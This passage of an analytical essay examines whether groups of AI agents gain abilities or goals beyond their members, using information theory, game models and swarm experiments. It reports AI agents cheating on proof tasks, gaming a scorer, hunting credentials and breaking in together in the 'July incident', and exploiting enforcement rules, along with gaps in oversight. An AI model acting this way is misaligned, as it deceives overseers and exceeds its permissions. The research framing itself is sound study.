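Anthropic argues for this view in the conclusion to its experiments, saying that making agents more intelligent, or aligning each one better, does not naturally lead to coordination. People coordinate with the help of institutions that took a very long time to develop. Reputation discourages manipulation. Courts discount testimony from people with an interest in the case but protect a lone witness, and peer review weighs an author's claims against a dissenting reviewer's.

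These institutions catch misplaced trust by changing what people gain or lose by what they say, not by making anyone a better judge of truth. AI agents have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to, so Anthropic calls for environments that put social pressure on agents, and for computing systems redesigned for participants that can copy and improve themselves.

Rules can strongly affect how a group behaves. In one small example, the countries that Jørgensen and colleagues simulated behaved like single agents under some voting rules but not under another.

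*A case study on emergent cheating and whistleblowing in autonomous research swarms* (2026) is a closer match. In it, six Google DeepMind researchers describe asking 100 agents, all running on the same model, to prove mathematical conjectures. Some agents began cheating when they reached harder, unsolved problems. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* reports that a quarter of the group responded to the cheating by auditing, boycotting or filing complaints. The complaints had no effect because, as the newsletter Import AI (2026) notes, nobody was actively monitoring the tool for filing them.

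Differences between models cannot explain why some of these agents cheated and others objected. On the environment view, the causes would be the difficult problems, a flaw in the automatic checker and the lack of anyone to act on a complaint. But the researchers write that cheating and whistleblowing both arose "without any external intervention", which fits the group-level view at least as well.

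Agents can also exploit the rules meant to constrain them. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied agents that compete for rewards, such as marketing agents that might post misleading content to attract attention. They found that misaligned agents exploited simple enforcement mechanisms to get ahead of their competitors. Proponents of the environment view therefore have to specify which rules would work.

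Tomašev and colleagues make the most detailed attempt. Their account of the danger belongs to the group-level view, but much of their remedy is a market with rules:

- Agents reach the outside world only through monitored channels.
- Each agent has an identity tied to a legal owner.
- Automatic circuit breakers slow or stop activity when it rises abnormally fast.
- Agents pay for the costs they impose on others. For example, one that fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant would pay a high fee.

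Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system of agents may be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can regulate visible transactions between agents but cannot easily inspect an AGI's internal reasoning. But the July agents' messages were visible too, and visibility helps little unless somebody is watching. Tomašev and colleagues also recognise that safety checks cost money, so careless agents could undercut careful ones.

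The environment view is weakest where different models behave differently under the same rules. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which groups of agents played a repeated game that rewards cooperation but tempts players to cheat. Successful strategies passed from one generation to the next. Claude groups cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time, GPT-4 groups started at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. The rules were the same for all three, so the difference must come from the models. The environment may still determine how strongly a model's tendency shows.

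### How each view explains the July incident

The group-level view emphasises what happened after the agents found each other. Their aims shifted, they built on one another's discoveries, and some took their peers' participation as a reason to continue.

Anderson, who wrote while outside investigations were still under way, offers two overlapping explanations. Contact may have made each agent more misaligned, or the swarm may itself have been an agent that was less aligned than its members. Removing one agent from the group with its memory intact and giving it a new task could help separate the two explanations. If contact changed the agent, some of the bad behaviour should persist. Anderson adds that an agent would probably not have found the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat.

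That caution supports the adding-up view. Nearly all the attackers that investigators sampled shared an interest in the scorer, as one might expect of copies of one model stuck on similar tasks. According to Anderson, OpenAI also believes that training agents to work under a coordinating agent was an important reason they deferred to others. An agent trained to accept assignments may readily accept one from an agent it doesn't know.

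On the environment view, OpenAI created the conditions for the unexpected behaviour by setting impossible tasks, turning off its usual safeguards and leaving the agents a shared service even after erasing their first message board. In preliminary experiments, break-ins fell sharply when OpenAI restored its products' normal instructions and software. This is the most direct support for any of the three explanations, because OpenAI changed something and measured the result. But it changed the instructions and the software together, so the result does not show which of them mattered.

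The three explanations are compatible. The attack may have needed a model inclined to collaborate, a place to exchange messages and a supply of impossible tasks. If removing any one of these would have prevented it, it makes no sense to assign each a percentage contribution. It is more useful to ask which changes would have stopped the attack, and the answer differs between the three views.

### What each view predicts

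Few of these writers state their views as forecasts, so most of the predictions below are inferences from their arguments. Each prediction is about a group that has done something unexpected.

| Point of disagreement | Group-level view | Adding-up view | Environment view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Connected agents outperform isolated ones on an equal budget, and tests of single agents do not predict the result | The gap closes once budgets are equal, and tests of single agents predict the result | The gap opens or closes as channels and rules change |
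| Abilities | The largest gains come from agents with complementary skills, information or access | Gains follow the number of attempts and tokens, whoever makes them | Gains depend on whether agents can share and check work |
| Goals | The group keeps heading for an outcome that no member pursues when alone | A single agent in the same situation shows the same aim, or the aim serves one that people assigned | The aim changes when the setting rewards something else |
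| Competition and resources | Agents develop strategies in response to one another that they do not show alone | Similar agents make the same choice at the same time, with or without contact | The same agents fight or settle depending on penalties and on how resources are shared out |
| Robustness | The behaviour survives the replacement of members but ends when contact ends | It survives the loss of contact but changes with the model | It survives a change of model but changes with the rules |
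| Speed | It appears suddenly once enough agents are in contact | It grows with the number of agents, or appears at once when all meet the same trigger | It follows soon after an opportunity opens and fades when the opportunity closes |

Robustness should separate the views most clearly, because under each view a different change would end the behaviour: cutting contact, replacing the model or rewriting the rules. But cutting contact also changes the environment, so if the behaviour then stops, either the group-level or the environment view could explain it. To tell these two apart, a researcher would also have to leave the agents in contact and change only the rewards or penalties.

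How suddenly a behaviour appears is a weaker test of where it comes from. A sudden change could mean that contact within the group had passed some threshold, or that hundreds of similar agents had met the same obstacle in the same hour. Researchers would need to know what isolated copies of the agents were doing at that moment to tell which had happened.

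## How to test whether a group is more than its members

The adding-up view is the easiest of the three to turn into a number. Suppose n agents work on the same task with no contact, and each succeeds with probability p. If their attempts are independent, the chance that they all fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.02 and n = 100, this is 87%. If a hundred such agents solve the task 87% of the time when connected, they do no better than they would separately.

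The formula can also set the baseline too high, because agents that share a model tend to fail on the same tasks. Suppose half the tasks are impossible for an isolated agent and each attempt at one of the others succeeds 4% of the time. The average success rate is still 2% per attempt, but a hundred isolated agents would solve only about 49% of the tasks. A group that solved 70% would fall short of the formula's 87%, even though it had solved some tasks that no isolated agent could. Researchers should therefore run the isolated agents and count their successes instead of calculating a baseline from an average.

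"At least one succeeds" is also useful only if somebody can tell which one did. That is easy when a program checks each answer, as in formal mathematics. Otherwise, the isolated agents need a rule for choosing among their hundred answers, such as a majority vote, and the group should also have to give a single answer.

Using only tasks that no agent has ever solved alone does not by itself avoid these problems. If an agent fails 300 times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, at least one of a hundred isolated agents would succeed 63% of the time. Even after 3,000 straight failures, that chance could still be about 10%. To show that an ability is out of reach for single agents, a researcher needs far more solo attempts than the group has members.

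### Information that only the whole contains

Success rates show whether a group does better than its members, but little about how. Information theory offers a way to study this. It measures information in bits, and learning the result of one fair coin flip provides 1 bit.

Suppose someone flips two fair coins and writes down 1 if they differ and 0 if they match, a rule called exclusive-or. A person who sees only one of the coins still has even odds of guessing the result, so each coin alone carries 0 bits of information about it. A person who sees both coins knows the result, so together the coins carry 1 bit. Information that several sources provide jointly but none provides alone is called synergy.

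Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers should call a system's behaviour emergent only if the system carries synergistic information about an outcome that matters for its task. With two sources, the total information splits into four parts:

total = unique to source 1 + unique to source 2 + redundant + synergistic

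Redundant information is what either source provides on its own. A researcher can measure the total information and the information in each source, but that gives three equations for four unknowns. To solve them, she has to define one of the parts, usually redundancy, and experts disagree about which definition is best.

The choice can change the answer considerably. If we toss two fair coins again but record 1 only when both land heads, the coins together carry 0.81 bits about the result, and each alone carries 0.31. One common definition sets redundancy equal to the information in the less informative source, which here leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Riedl and Rosas use a different method, which counts only the information about the result that could be revealed without revealing anything about either coin on its own, and this gives 0.31 bits. Both methods give exactly 1 bit for exclusive-or,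 but they differ in mixed cases, and real groups of agents are nearly always mixed.

A more basic limitation is that synergy does not require interaction. The two coins never affect each other, and all of the synergy comes from the rule that combines them. Two agents that had never communicated would show just as much if a program compared their answers in the same way. An emergent ability must show synergy, but finding synergy does not prove that the agents interacted or achieved anything by interacting.

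Riedl and Rosas also conclude that perfectly synchronised copies can provide only redundant information. Synergy requires the parts to differ in what they do, though a difference in context is enough. Copies of one model that have read different messages, like most of the agents in the July attack, could meet that requirement.

### Ten agents and a hidden number

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* applies these ideas to groups of language models. Its author, Christoph Riedl of Northeastern University, had ten copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 play a guessing game. In each round every agent picked a whole number from 0 to 50, and the ten numbers had to add up to a hidden target. The agents couldn't see one another's guesses and didn't know how many others were playing. After each round they learned only whether the group's total was too high or too low.

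Agents do badly in this game when they think alike. If all ten pick the same number, their total is a multiple of ten, so they can never reach a target of 137. They could reach it if seven picked 14 and three picked 13, but no agent can tell from the feedback which number to choose. Groups of similar agents tend to overshoot together and then undershoot together.

Riedl ran 200 groups under each of three prompts. The first gave only the rules and advice to start from the middle of the remaining range. The second added a persona with a name, a job and a personality. The third kept the personas and told agents to think about what the others might guess and to adjust their own guesses to complement the group.

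He used two main measures of synergy. One concerns the group's error, meaning its total minus the target:

score = I(error now; error next round) − sum over all agents of I(agent's guess now; error next round)

Here I(x; y) is the number of bits that x carries about y. A positive score means that the group's current error carries more information about its next error than the separate guesses do, even when their contributions are added up. A negative score does not rule out synergy, because the formula can subtract the same information more than once. If all ten agents carry the same bit, it subtracts that bit ten times.

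The other measure estimates how much two agents' current guesses jointly reveal about their next guesses, beyond what either guess reveals alone. A group of ten has 45 pairs, and Riedl used the median of the pairs' scores as the group's score.

Estimates of information from short records tend to be too high, so he needed to know what the scores would be without coordination. He recalculated them after shuffling the data in two ways. Swapping guesses among the agents within a round preserves the group's total but destroys any lasting roles. Rearranging short blocks of rounds keeps simultaneous guesses together but breaks the link from one block to the next. He also removed trends over time and simulated simple agents that each searched for the number mechanically, without allowing for the others' adjustments.

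### What the guessing game establishes

About 32% of the groups showed significant synergy on the pairwise measure, compared with about 5% expected by chance. The share was 37% with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and 18% when agents also had to think about the others.

The measure based on the group's error gave a less clear result. Only 3.5% of groups were individually significant, slightly fewer than chance would produce. Riedl's combined evidence from all the groups was highly significant, but a few extreme groups can produce that result. His better evidence is that the median score was above zero under every prompt after he corrected for bias. The typical group therefore seems to have had a little synergy, but too little to detect in most groups individually.

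The results also depended on the method. Riedl normally sorted the guesses into two categories, high and low. When he used three and removed time trends, he found synergy on the pairwise measure under the plain and persona prompts, but not under the prompt to think about others (p = 0.991). When he used three but compared the groups with his mechanical agents instead, he found synergy only under the prompt to think about others (p = 0.025). He considers the comparison with mechanical agents the stricter test and attributes the discrepancy to sparse data. If he is right, the data are also too sparse to show which prompt produces the most synergy.

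His evidence that prompts change how a group coordinates is stronger. He measured how well three agents' guesses together predicted the group's next error. The corrected value was close to zero with the plain and persona prompts and clearly positive when agents thought about the others (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). But adding a third agent's guess to those of the best pair barely improved the prediction, which suggests that each agent was aligning with the shared feedback rather than forming a more intricate three-way pattern. Their coordination was also unsurprising, since the prompt told them to complement the group. The groups with the plain prompt are therefore better evidence of what arises without instruction.

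Coordination did not clearly make the groups more successful. Success rates did not differ significantly among the three prompts, although with 200 groups per prompt the experiment could easily have missed a difference of 10 percentage points. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups did better when they had both (p = 0.014), which fits the idea that a team needs a common aim as well as different contributions.

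Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models. Groups of Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B solved the task only 5.5% to 14% of the time, depending on the prompt, while groups of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash solved it 60% to 75% of the time. Taken together, the Llama groups still passed the pairwise test for synergy, and at least 80% of them contained agents with measurably different habits. So a group can have structure that its members lack and still be bad at its task.

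Riedl says he did not try to show that teams beat a single agent, and on this task they almost certainly wouldn't. A single agent choosing the total itself could find any target from 0 to 500 in at most nine guesses by halving the range each time. The game is hard only because ten agents have to share the choice, so it can reveal coordination but not a group capability in the strict sense.

To use information decomposition, researchers need a record of what each agent did over many rounds, and they must decide beforehand what counts as a part, an outcome and a time step. A full decomposition is impractical with more than five sources, so researchers use pairs or summary scores instead. Pairs can miss patterns that need three or more agents. For a message board with hundreds of contributors, even the choice of parts would be contentious. Riedl and Rosas recommend that researchers state these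 choices openly, try at least one alternative to each, and check that their software gives the right answer for simple cases such as exclusive-or. They also warn that synergy in observed data does not establish a cause. To establish one, a researcher has to randomly vary one factor, as Riedl did with the prompts.

### When a single agent can stand in for the group

A group's goals need a different kind of test. Jørgensen and colleagues turn Dennett's rule into a procedure. One of their smaller examples shows how it works and why a shared objective is not enough.

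Two agents each choose 0 or 1. If both choose 1, each receives 2 points. If both choose 0, each receives 1 point. If they choose differently, neither receives anything. The agents have exactly the same interests, so it seems natural to treat them as one agent that wants points. The procedure checks whether that is justified:

1. Write a detailed model of the group. It includes the two choices, the payoffs, and a rule for how each agent's policy responds to the payoffs and to the other agent's policy. Here each agent picks its best response to whatever the other is doing.
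2. Write a simple model with one agent that chooses both numbers and receives the same payoffs.
3. Specify how outcomes translate. Here, a pair of separate choices in the detailed model becomes one joint choice in the simple model.
4. Specify how interventions translate. If a researcher changes the payoffs in the detailed model, the same change applies in the simple one.
5. Compare the behaviour that each model predicts, both when nobody intervenes and after every permitted intervention. The predictions must always match.
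6. Confirm that the single agent responds rationally to its supposed objective in every situation, and that its behaviour changes in at least some of them.

In this example, the two models make different predictions even without an intervention. The single agent always chooses 1 and 1, because that earns 2 points and 0 and 0 earns only 1. The two separate agents may do the same, but they can also get stuck at 0 and 0, since an agent that switches alone would drop from 1 point to 0. The detailed model allows two stable outcomes and the simple model only one, so the pair does not count as a single agent.

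The conclusion changes if each agent assumes the other will adapt to its choice. Both then choose 1, the predictions match, and the simple model is a valid summary. Jørgensen and colleagues note that such alternatives to best-response reasoning may be especially relevant for AI agents that interact with copies of themselves. Whether two identical agents form a collective agent may therefore depend on what each believes about the other, as well as on what they want.

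Exact matches are unlikely outside small examples, so in their voting simulation the researchers measured how closely the two models agreed. A neural network learned the translation between citizens' preferences and countries' preferences from 1,000 sets of changes to the citizens' preferences, and the researchers tested it on 500 new ones. Testing on new cases is essential because a flexible enough translation could make almost any account of a group's goal fit the behaviour used to train it.

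The simulation's best result, which came from the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, should be discounted somewhat. Under that rule, a country maximises the sum of its citizens' utilities, which has the same mathematical form as the utility function the researchers assumed for the country, so they knew in advance that an exact translation existed. They had no such guarantee for median voting, so its 88.6% reduction in error is more informative.

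This method requires either a reliable model of every member or the ability to rerun the group under many different conditions, and the researcher must decide which interventions count. It describes groups that have settled into a stable pattern and cannot easily represent agents that are still learning or that cycle among strategies. Jørgensen and colleagues suggest applications to language-model agents but test none. A researcher could run the same group under dozens of different rewards, fit a single goal to half of the runs and use it to predict the rest. If those predictions are more accurate than predictions based on how the agents behave in isolation, there is some reason to say the group has a goal.

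### Members can be good while the group is bad

Even a reliable group score can mislead if nobody has measured the members separately. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study cases where people each hand decisions to an AI agent and the agents then interact. They distinguish capability (how well players pursue their preferences) from alignment (how similar those preferences are), and measure both for individuals and for the group.

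In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway worth 6 points and a coast road worth 2. If both take the motorway, each loses 3 points to congestion, and if both take the coast road, each loses 2. The motorway is each car's best choice whatever the other does, so two competent cars both take it and get 3 points each. If they split up, one gets 6 and the other 2, for an average of 4. The ideal average would be 6, but the cars can't both have the motorway to themselves.

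The gap between 6 and 4 exists because the cars have incompatible goals, so greater skill cannot close it. The gap between 4 and 3 is a failure to coordinate. Neither gap comes from a mistake by an individual car. Sourbut and colleagues prove that a group can lose an arbitrarily large amount of welfare in this way, even if every agent is perfectly competent and shares its owner's preferences exactly.

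They define an agent's individual capability as 1 − ε, where ε is the fraction of the available benefit that the agent misses, given what everyone else is doing. Suppose one of two cars is already on the motorway. The other can get 3 points by joining it or 2 by taking the coast road. Joining gives a capability of 1, the coast road gives 0, and a coin toss between them gives 0.5. Taking the coast road would help the group most, but it earns the car the lowest possible individual score.

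Individual alignment measures how closely an agent's utility function matches its owner's. Both functions are first rescaled, because adding a constant to all the scores or doubling them doesn't change the preferences they represent. The alignment score is 1 minus half the distance between the rescaled functions. An agent scores 1 if it has the same preferences as its owner and 0 if it has the opposite preferences.

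Scoring the group and its members separately prevents the common error of mistaking individual improvement for a group effect. If a developer connects ten agents and gives them a better model at the same time, the group may improve only because each member did. Skilled agents can also get in each other's way, so that the group scores poorly even though its members are capable.

The approach requires knowing everyone's preferences, which is easy in a game with a payoff table but difficult with language models. It also assumes that each person has exactly one agent. Its most important limitation for studying unexpected goals is that it evaluates a group against preferences its members and their owners already have. If the group pursued something none of them wanted, the measures could show a loss of welfare but would not identify the new goal.

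### A decisive comparison

The best evidence would come from an experiment that changes only the contact between agents. Anthropic has compared a coordinated swarm with isolated agents per token used, but removing contact also removes the other effects of messages, which take time to read, interrupt agents and may encourage them to keep trying. A fuller experiment would compare several conditions with the same model, instructions, tools, tasks and total number of tokens.

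| Condition | What the agents receive |
|---|---|
| One agent | The whole budget, with a notebook that survives from one run to the next |
| Isolated agents | No messages |
| Scrambled messages | Messages from groups working on unrelated tasks, matched in number, length and timing |
| Replayed messages | Messages that another group wrote about the same task, which do not respond to anything these agents do |
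| Shared channel | Live messages from one another |

Suppose isolated agents solve 40% of the tasks, agents with scrambled messages 30% and agents with a live channel 45%. The channel's net benefit is only 5 points. But scrambled messages lower the success rate by 10 points through wasted effort, so the content of the real messages adds 15. Comparing only connected and isolated agents would miss most of that effect. If scrambled messages raised the success rate instead, something other than their content would have to explain the gain.

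Giving agents recorded messages from another group tests whether they benefit from interacting or only from the information in the messages. If they do just as well with the recorded messages, a written guide would work equally well and they gain nothing from responding to one another. If they do clearly better with live messages, they benefit from adapting to each other, which is closer to what termites do when they build a mound.

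Comparing the group with a single agent tests for a group capability in the strict sense. The single agent has a notebook because otherwise the group might win only by storing more information on its message board than one agent can hold in working memory.

None of these controls is perfect. Agents may notice that scrambled messages make no sense and ignore them, or waste effort trying to decode them. A researcher can check how often this happens by reading a sample of the agents' reasoning. Isolation also needs checking, since OpenAI's July agents were also supposed to be isolated.

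The number of runs matters more than the number of agents. Because the members of a group influence one another, a run with 1,200 connected agents counts as one observation of a group, not 1,200. A researcher needs nearly 400 runs in each condition to distinguish a success rate of 40% from 50% by the usual statistical standards. About 40 would be enough to distinguish 40% from 70%. Experiments with large groups that run for days will therefore detect only large effects, unless someone funds hundreds of runs.

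The runs should also be comparable in length. In the guessing game, a group stopped as soon as it succeeded, so the worst groups played longest and had the most time to develop coordination. This could make coordination look like a cause of failure. Riedl therefore related success to coordination in the first ten rounds only, but about 23% of the groups had already finished by then, and he had to adjust the statistics for their absence.

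Once the basic comparison works, the researcher can vary one condition at a time, such as the model, the number of agents or the difficulty of the task, and repeat every arm of the comparison each time. To study goals, she would record what the agents try to obtain as well as whether they succeed. If OpenAI had given the July agents' impossible tasks to truly isolated agents, it could have seen how many started investigating the scorer or looking for credentials on their own. It could then have changed what the scorer rewarded and watched whether connected groups changed what they tried to obtain.

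These tests require control over every agent in the group. A company can isolate its own agents and scramble their messages, but on the open internet, where unknown parties run many of the other agents, no one can run the isolated condition for the whole group. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out that agents increasingly deal with agents from other organisations, and that failures can arise in interactions that no single organisation's controls reach. They list the evaluation of multi-agent systems as a remaining research gap.

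## When complementary skills and the kind of task give a group new abilities

In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment that comes close to comparing connected agents with isolated ones. Anthropic gave 45 agents a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them all, in the same prompt, to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided whether each flaw was new and genuine. Anthropic compared this swarm with its usual method, in which isolated agents each search an assigned part of the code.

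With Claude Mythos Preview, the swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, and the isolated agents found 21 using 6.5 million. That is about 9.9 flaws per million tokens for the swarm and 3.2 for the isolated agents. But the swarm could search anywhere, while Anthropic had pointed the isolated agents at each project's core directories, and roughly half of the swarm's finds lay outside those directories. Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token within them. Counting only finds in the core directories, the swarm's rate falls to roughly 5 flaws per million tokens, and the isolated agents found so few flaws that chance could account for much of the remaining difference. However, this calculation understates the swarm's rate because it includes the tokens used to search elsewhere. The forum may have helped modestly, but the experiment isn't good evidence that it tripled the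 number of flaws found per token.

Only 12 flaws appeared on both lists, so Anthropic calls the two methods largely complementary. Those 12 make up a larger share of the isolated agents' list, which had 21 flaws. The swarm missed the other nine even though it used about four times as many tokens, so neither search found every flaw.

None of this shows that the group had an ability a single agent lacks. There is no evidence that any of the 266 flaws was beyond a single agent, and nobody gave one agent the whole 27 million tokens. The agents in the swarm built tools for themselves and specialised in particular kinds of flaws, and Anthropic predicts that this sort of cooperation will eventually beat uncoordinated search. But the swarm found flaws at a roughly constant rate. It should have sped up if its tools and expertise were accumulating, unless the remaining flaws were getting harder to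 find at about the same pace.

The most useful missing comparison is with 45 isolated agents that can also search anywhere, counting duplicate finds once. Copies of one model tend to make similar choices, so these agents would probably search the same files. The forum's main contribution may have been to prevent this overlap. For the isolated agents that were tested, a person prevented it by assigning each one its own part of the code. A swarm of Claude Opus 4.8 agents found only 41 flaws, so the choice of model probably mattered at least as much as the forum.

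### Building one thing together

Agents searching for flaws hardly depend on each other, because a flaw one agent misses does not spoil another's work. Agents building a large program depend on each other more. Anthropic told swarms of 10 to 80 agents to create a text-based open-world fantasy game for web browsers, and gave each swarm a forum, a shared code repository and 12 hours.

Every game was bad, with a confusing interface and a speed unsuited to human players. The swarms differed more in how they worked than in the quality of their games. Anthropic counted the pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that the agents merged into the main version, and measured how much of each file other agents had written. A swarm that merges most of its changes to heavily shared files is coordinating well.

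Swarms of the two oldest models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, merged only a small fraction of their changes, and that fraction fell steeply as the number of agents rose. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 opened 980. Both left most of them unfinished, often because the changes conflicted. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only Sonnet 5 had a high merge rate while its agents worked on a fair amount of shared code.

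Agents that each write separate files and rarely edit anyone else's do little more than add their individual work together, even if the files merge smoothly. Sonnet 5's swarms came closer to working jointly, but this didn't improve their game.

Anthropic also varied the instructions. One prompt told agents only to form teams and work together, another specified the teams (programming, artistic direction, play testing), and another made one agent the chief executive and told the rest to take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. Assigning different job titles evidently does not give agents different abilities, at least when they all run on the same model.

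### Why copies add less than their number suggests

A second opinion is worth most when the second agent makes different mistakes. Suppose that n agents each estimate some quantity, that each estimate has an error with variance v, and that the errors of any two agents have correlation r. The average of their estimates then has an error with variance

v × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

whereas the average of m agents with independent errors would have variance v / m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent agents that the group is worth:

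m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

A hundred agents with r = 0.2 are therefore equivalent to 100 / 20.8, or about 4.8, independent agents. Adding more hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is 5 here.

| Error correlation r | 10 agents are worth | 100 agents are worth | 1,000 agents are worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

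The formula comes from survey statistics. People from the same neighbourhood tend to give similar answers, so a pollster learns less from them than from the same number of people spread across different neighbourhoods. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) applies the formula to language models that judge other models' work. If five judges have an error correlation of 0.8, their unanimous verdict provides about as much evidence as that of 1.2 independent judges.

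Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) point out in *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* that copies of one model have correlated errors even when the copies don't communicate, because some questions are harder for that model than others. Suppose the model answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time. The correlation between copies is then 0.64, and a hundred copies are equivalent to fewer than two independent agents. A majority vote would be right on nearly every easy question and wrong on nearly every hard one, so the group would score 50%, the same as a single copy's average.

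With a reliable checker, the same hundred copies would reach close to 100% accuracy, because at least one of them will be right on almost every hard question. The formula's limit therefore applies to groups that average or vote, but not to groups that can recognise a correct answer.

Fortuna and Bertalanič describe this difference with terms that the psychologist Ivan Steiner used for human groups in 1972. In a disjunctive task, the group succeeds if one member finds the answer and the others recognise it. In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' estimates so that their errors may cancel. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested teams of up to 30 copies of 13 fairly small models. On school mathematics problems, the chance that at least one copy was right rose from 34.3% for a single agent to 54.4% for 30, but voting achieved almost none of this improvement.

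Averaging did little better on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of unfamiliar quantities. A single agent came within a factor of ten of the reference answer 31.6% of the time, and the average of 30 agents did so 33.4% of the time. At least one of the 30 was that close 57.3% of the time, but averaging does not identify which one. About 87% of the squared error came from biases shared by all copies of a model. Some of the benchmark's reference answers are implausible, which may inflate that share.

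### When talking makes agents more alike

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested whether conversation can help a group recognise its best answer. They used debates in which agents read each other's answers and could revise their own. On difficult multiple-choice questions, 30 debating copies of a small model produced hardly more variety of answers than one copy. The copies already agreed almost completely before the debate began, so it had little variety to remove.

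The effect of contact between agents was clearer on mathematics problems. When 30 agents only reconsidered their own answers, they ended up with as much variety as about six independent agents, compared with about 1.8 when they debated. Individual agents corrected more errors than they introduced, but the team did no better than teams whose agents had no contact with each other.

Their experiment included something close to the scrambled-message control. Some agents read answers of the right length to other questions, and in groups of identical agents these irrelevant messages helped about as much on mathematics as reconsidering one's own answer. Reconsideration alone added up to 18 percentage points, and real debate stayed within 3 points of it, so most of the apparent benefit of debate came from having another chance to answer. Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same pattern with their 13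 models. Revision raised accuracy on school mathematics by 26.5 points with one peer and 26.6 with 29 peers. They suspect much of this gain arose because the prompt had asked for an answer before any explanation, so revising gave the agents their first chance to reason.

These experiments mostly used models with 20 billion parameters or fewer to answer short questions, so they may be a poor guide to how frontier agents behave over several days. But they do show that comparing a team's performance before and after a discussion is not enough to establish that the discussion caused any improvement.

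### Mixed teams

If shared errors hold back teams of copies of the same model, combining different models should help. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, combining models was the only change that lowered the correlation between agents enough to raise the limit on variety. Changing how many peers each agent could see or how many rounds they talked didn't lower it enough.

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although they had no publicly known connection. More accurate models also tended to share more of their errors. If that trend has continued, mixing today's best models may add less variety than mixing older ones did.

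More variety does not guarantee a better answer either. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but when several models were wrong they usually picked the same wrong option, so counting votes could not show which model was right.

Fortuna and Bertalanič found a similar limit on disjunctive tasks, where mixed teams beat their average member but not their strongest. On Fermi problems, however, a mixed team of five small models outperformed every member. The difference makes sense because estimates, unlike proofs, can be usefully averaged, so one model's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate even if neither model can identify which is closer to the truth.

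Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 13 mixed teams on web research, which is closer to the work of deployed agents. When a central agent directed the others, mixed teams scored on average 12.6 points below teams using only the stronger model. When the agents debated as equals, mixed teams scored 2 points higher, and the researchers attribute most of that to the stronger model. In one exception, a team of strong Claude models directed by a weak one scored 42%, compared with 32% for an all-strong team. With so many combinations and so few tasks, this could be chance, but it could also mean that the agents doing the work matter more than the one directing them.

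### Tasks that divide and tasks that do not

The web research experiment is a small part of a study by Kim and colleagues from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The study first appeared in December 2025, and its current version covers 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. It compared a single agent with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In the first kind, the agents worked alone and a final step joined their outputs. In the second, a central agent directed the rest. In the third, the agents debated as equals, and the fourth combined central direction with debate.

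| Kind of task | One agent | Isolated agents, outputs joined | Best connected team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 21% | 34.7% |
| Office tasks with many tools | 62.9% | about 56% | 66.4% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | 44.4% | 51.1% |
| Crafting in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 34.6% |

Performance on financial analysis improved by 81% in relative terms under a central coordinator, while performance on crafting fell by 70% with isolated agents. The researchers attribute the difference to how well each task divides into parts that agents can do at the same time. A question about a merger divides easily because one agent can read the news, another can read the company's regulatory filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations. The coordinator then combines their findings. A single agent has to do these tasks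 in turn and can't put enough effort into each.

In crafting, each step depends on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, places the materials and crafts the item. In the team, the central coordinator assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see. Only the third agent did anything necessary. The team shared a fixed budget, and the messages used up part of what the agents needed to keep track of the game.

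The isolated agents' results are the most relevant to the question of group ability, and they give some support to both views. In finance, about 20 of the 28 percentage points came without any contact between agents, which favours the adding-up view. But in every row the best of the three connected teams beat the isolated agents, by roughly 7 to 18 points, which favours the group-level view. The isolated agents may have been held back by the final step that joined their outputs, an unusually poor method that neither compared their answers nor took a vote. Choosing the best of three connected designs after seeing the results also favours the connected teams. On a sixth benchmark, of command-line tasks, a centrally directed team scored 27.8%, below both one agent (34.4%) and isolated agents (35.0%).

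The budgets may also have been unequal. Kim and colleagues say they matched the systems on reasoning tokens, at an average of 4,800 per attempt. Yet they report that single agents achieved about three times as many successes per thousand tokens as centrally directed teams, although the two had nearly identical overall success rates. The matching probably left out much of what team members read and wrote to each other. If so, even the finance result may be partly due to extra computation.

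### A rule of thumb and its first hard test

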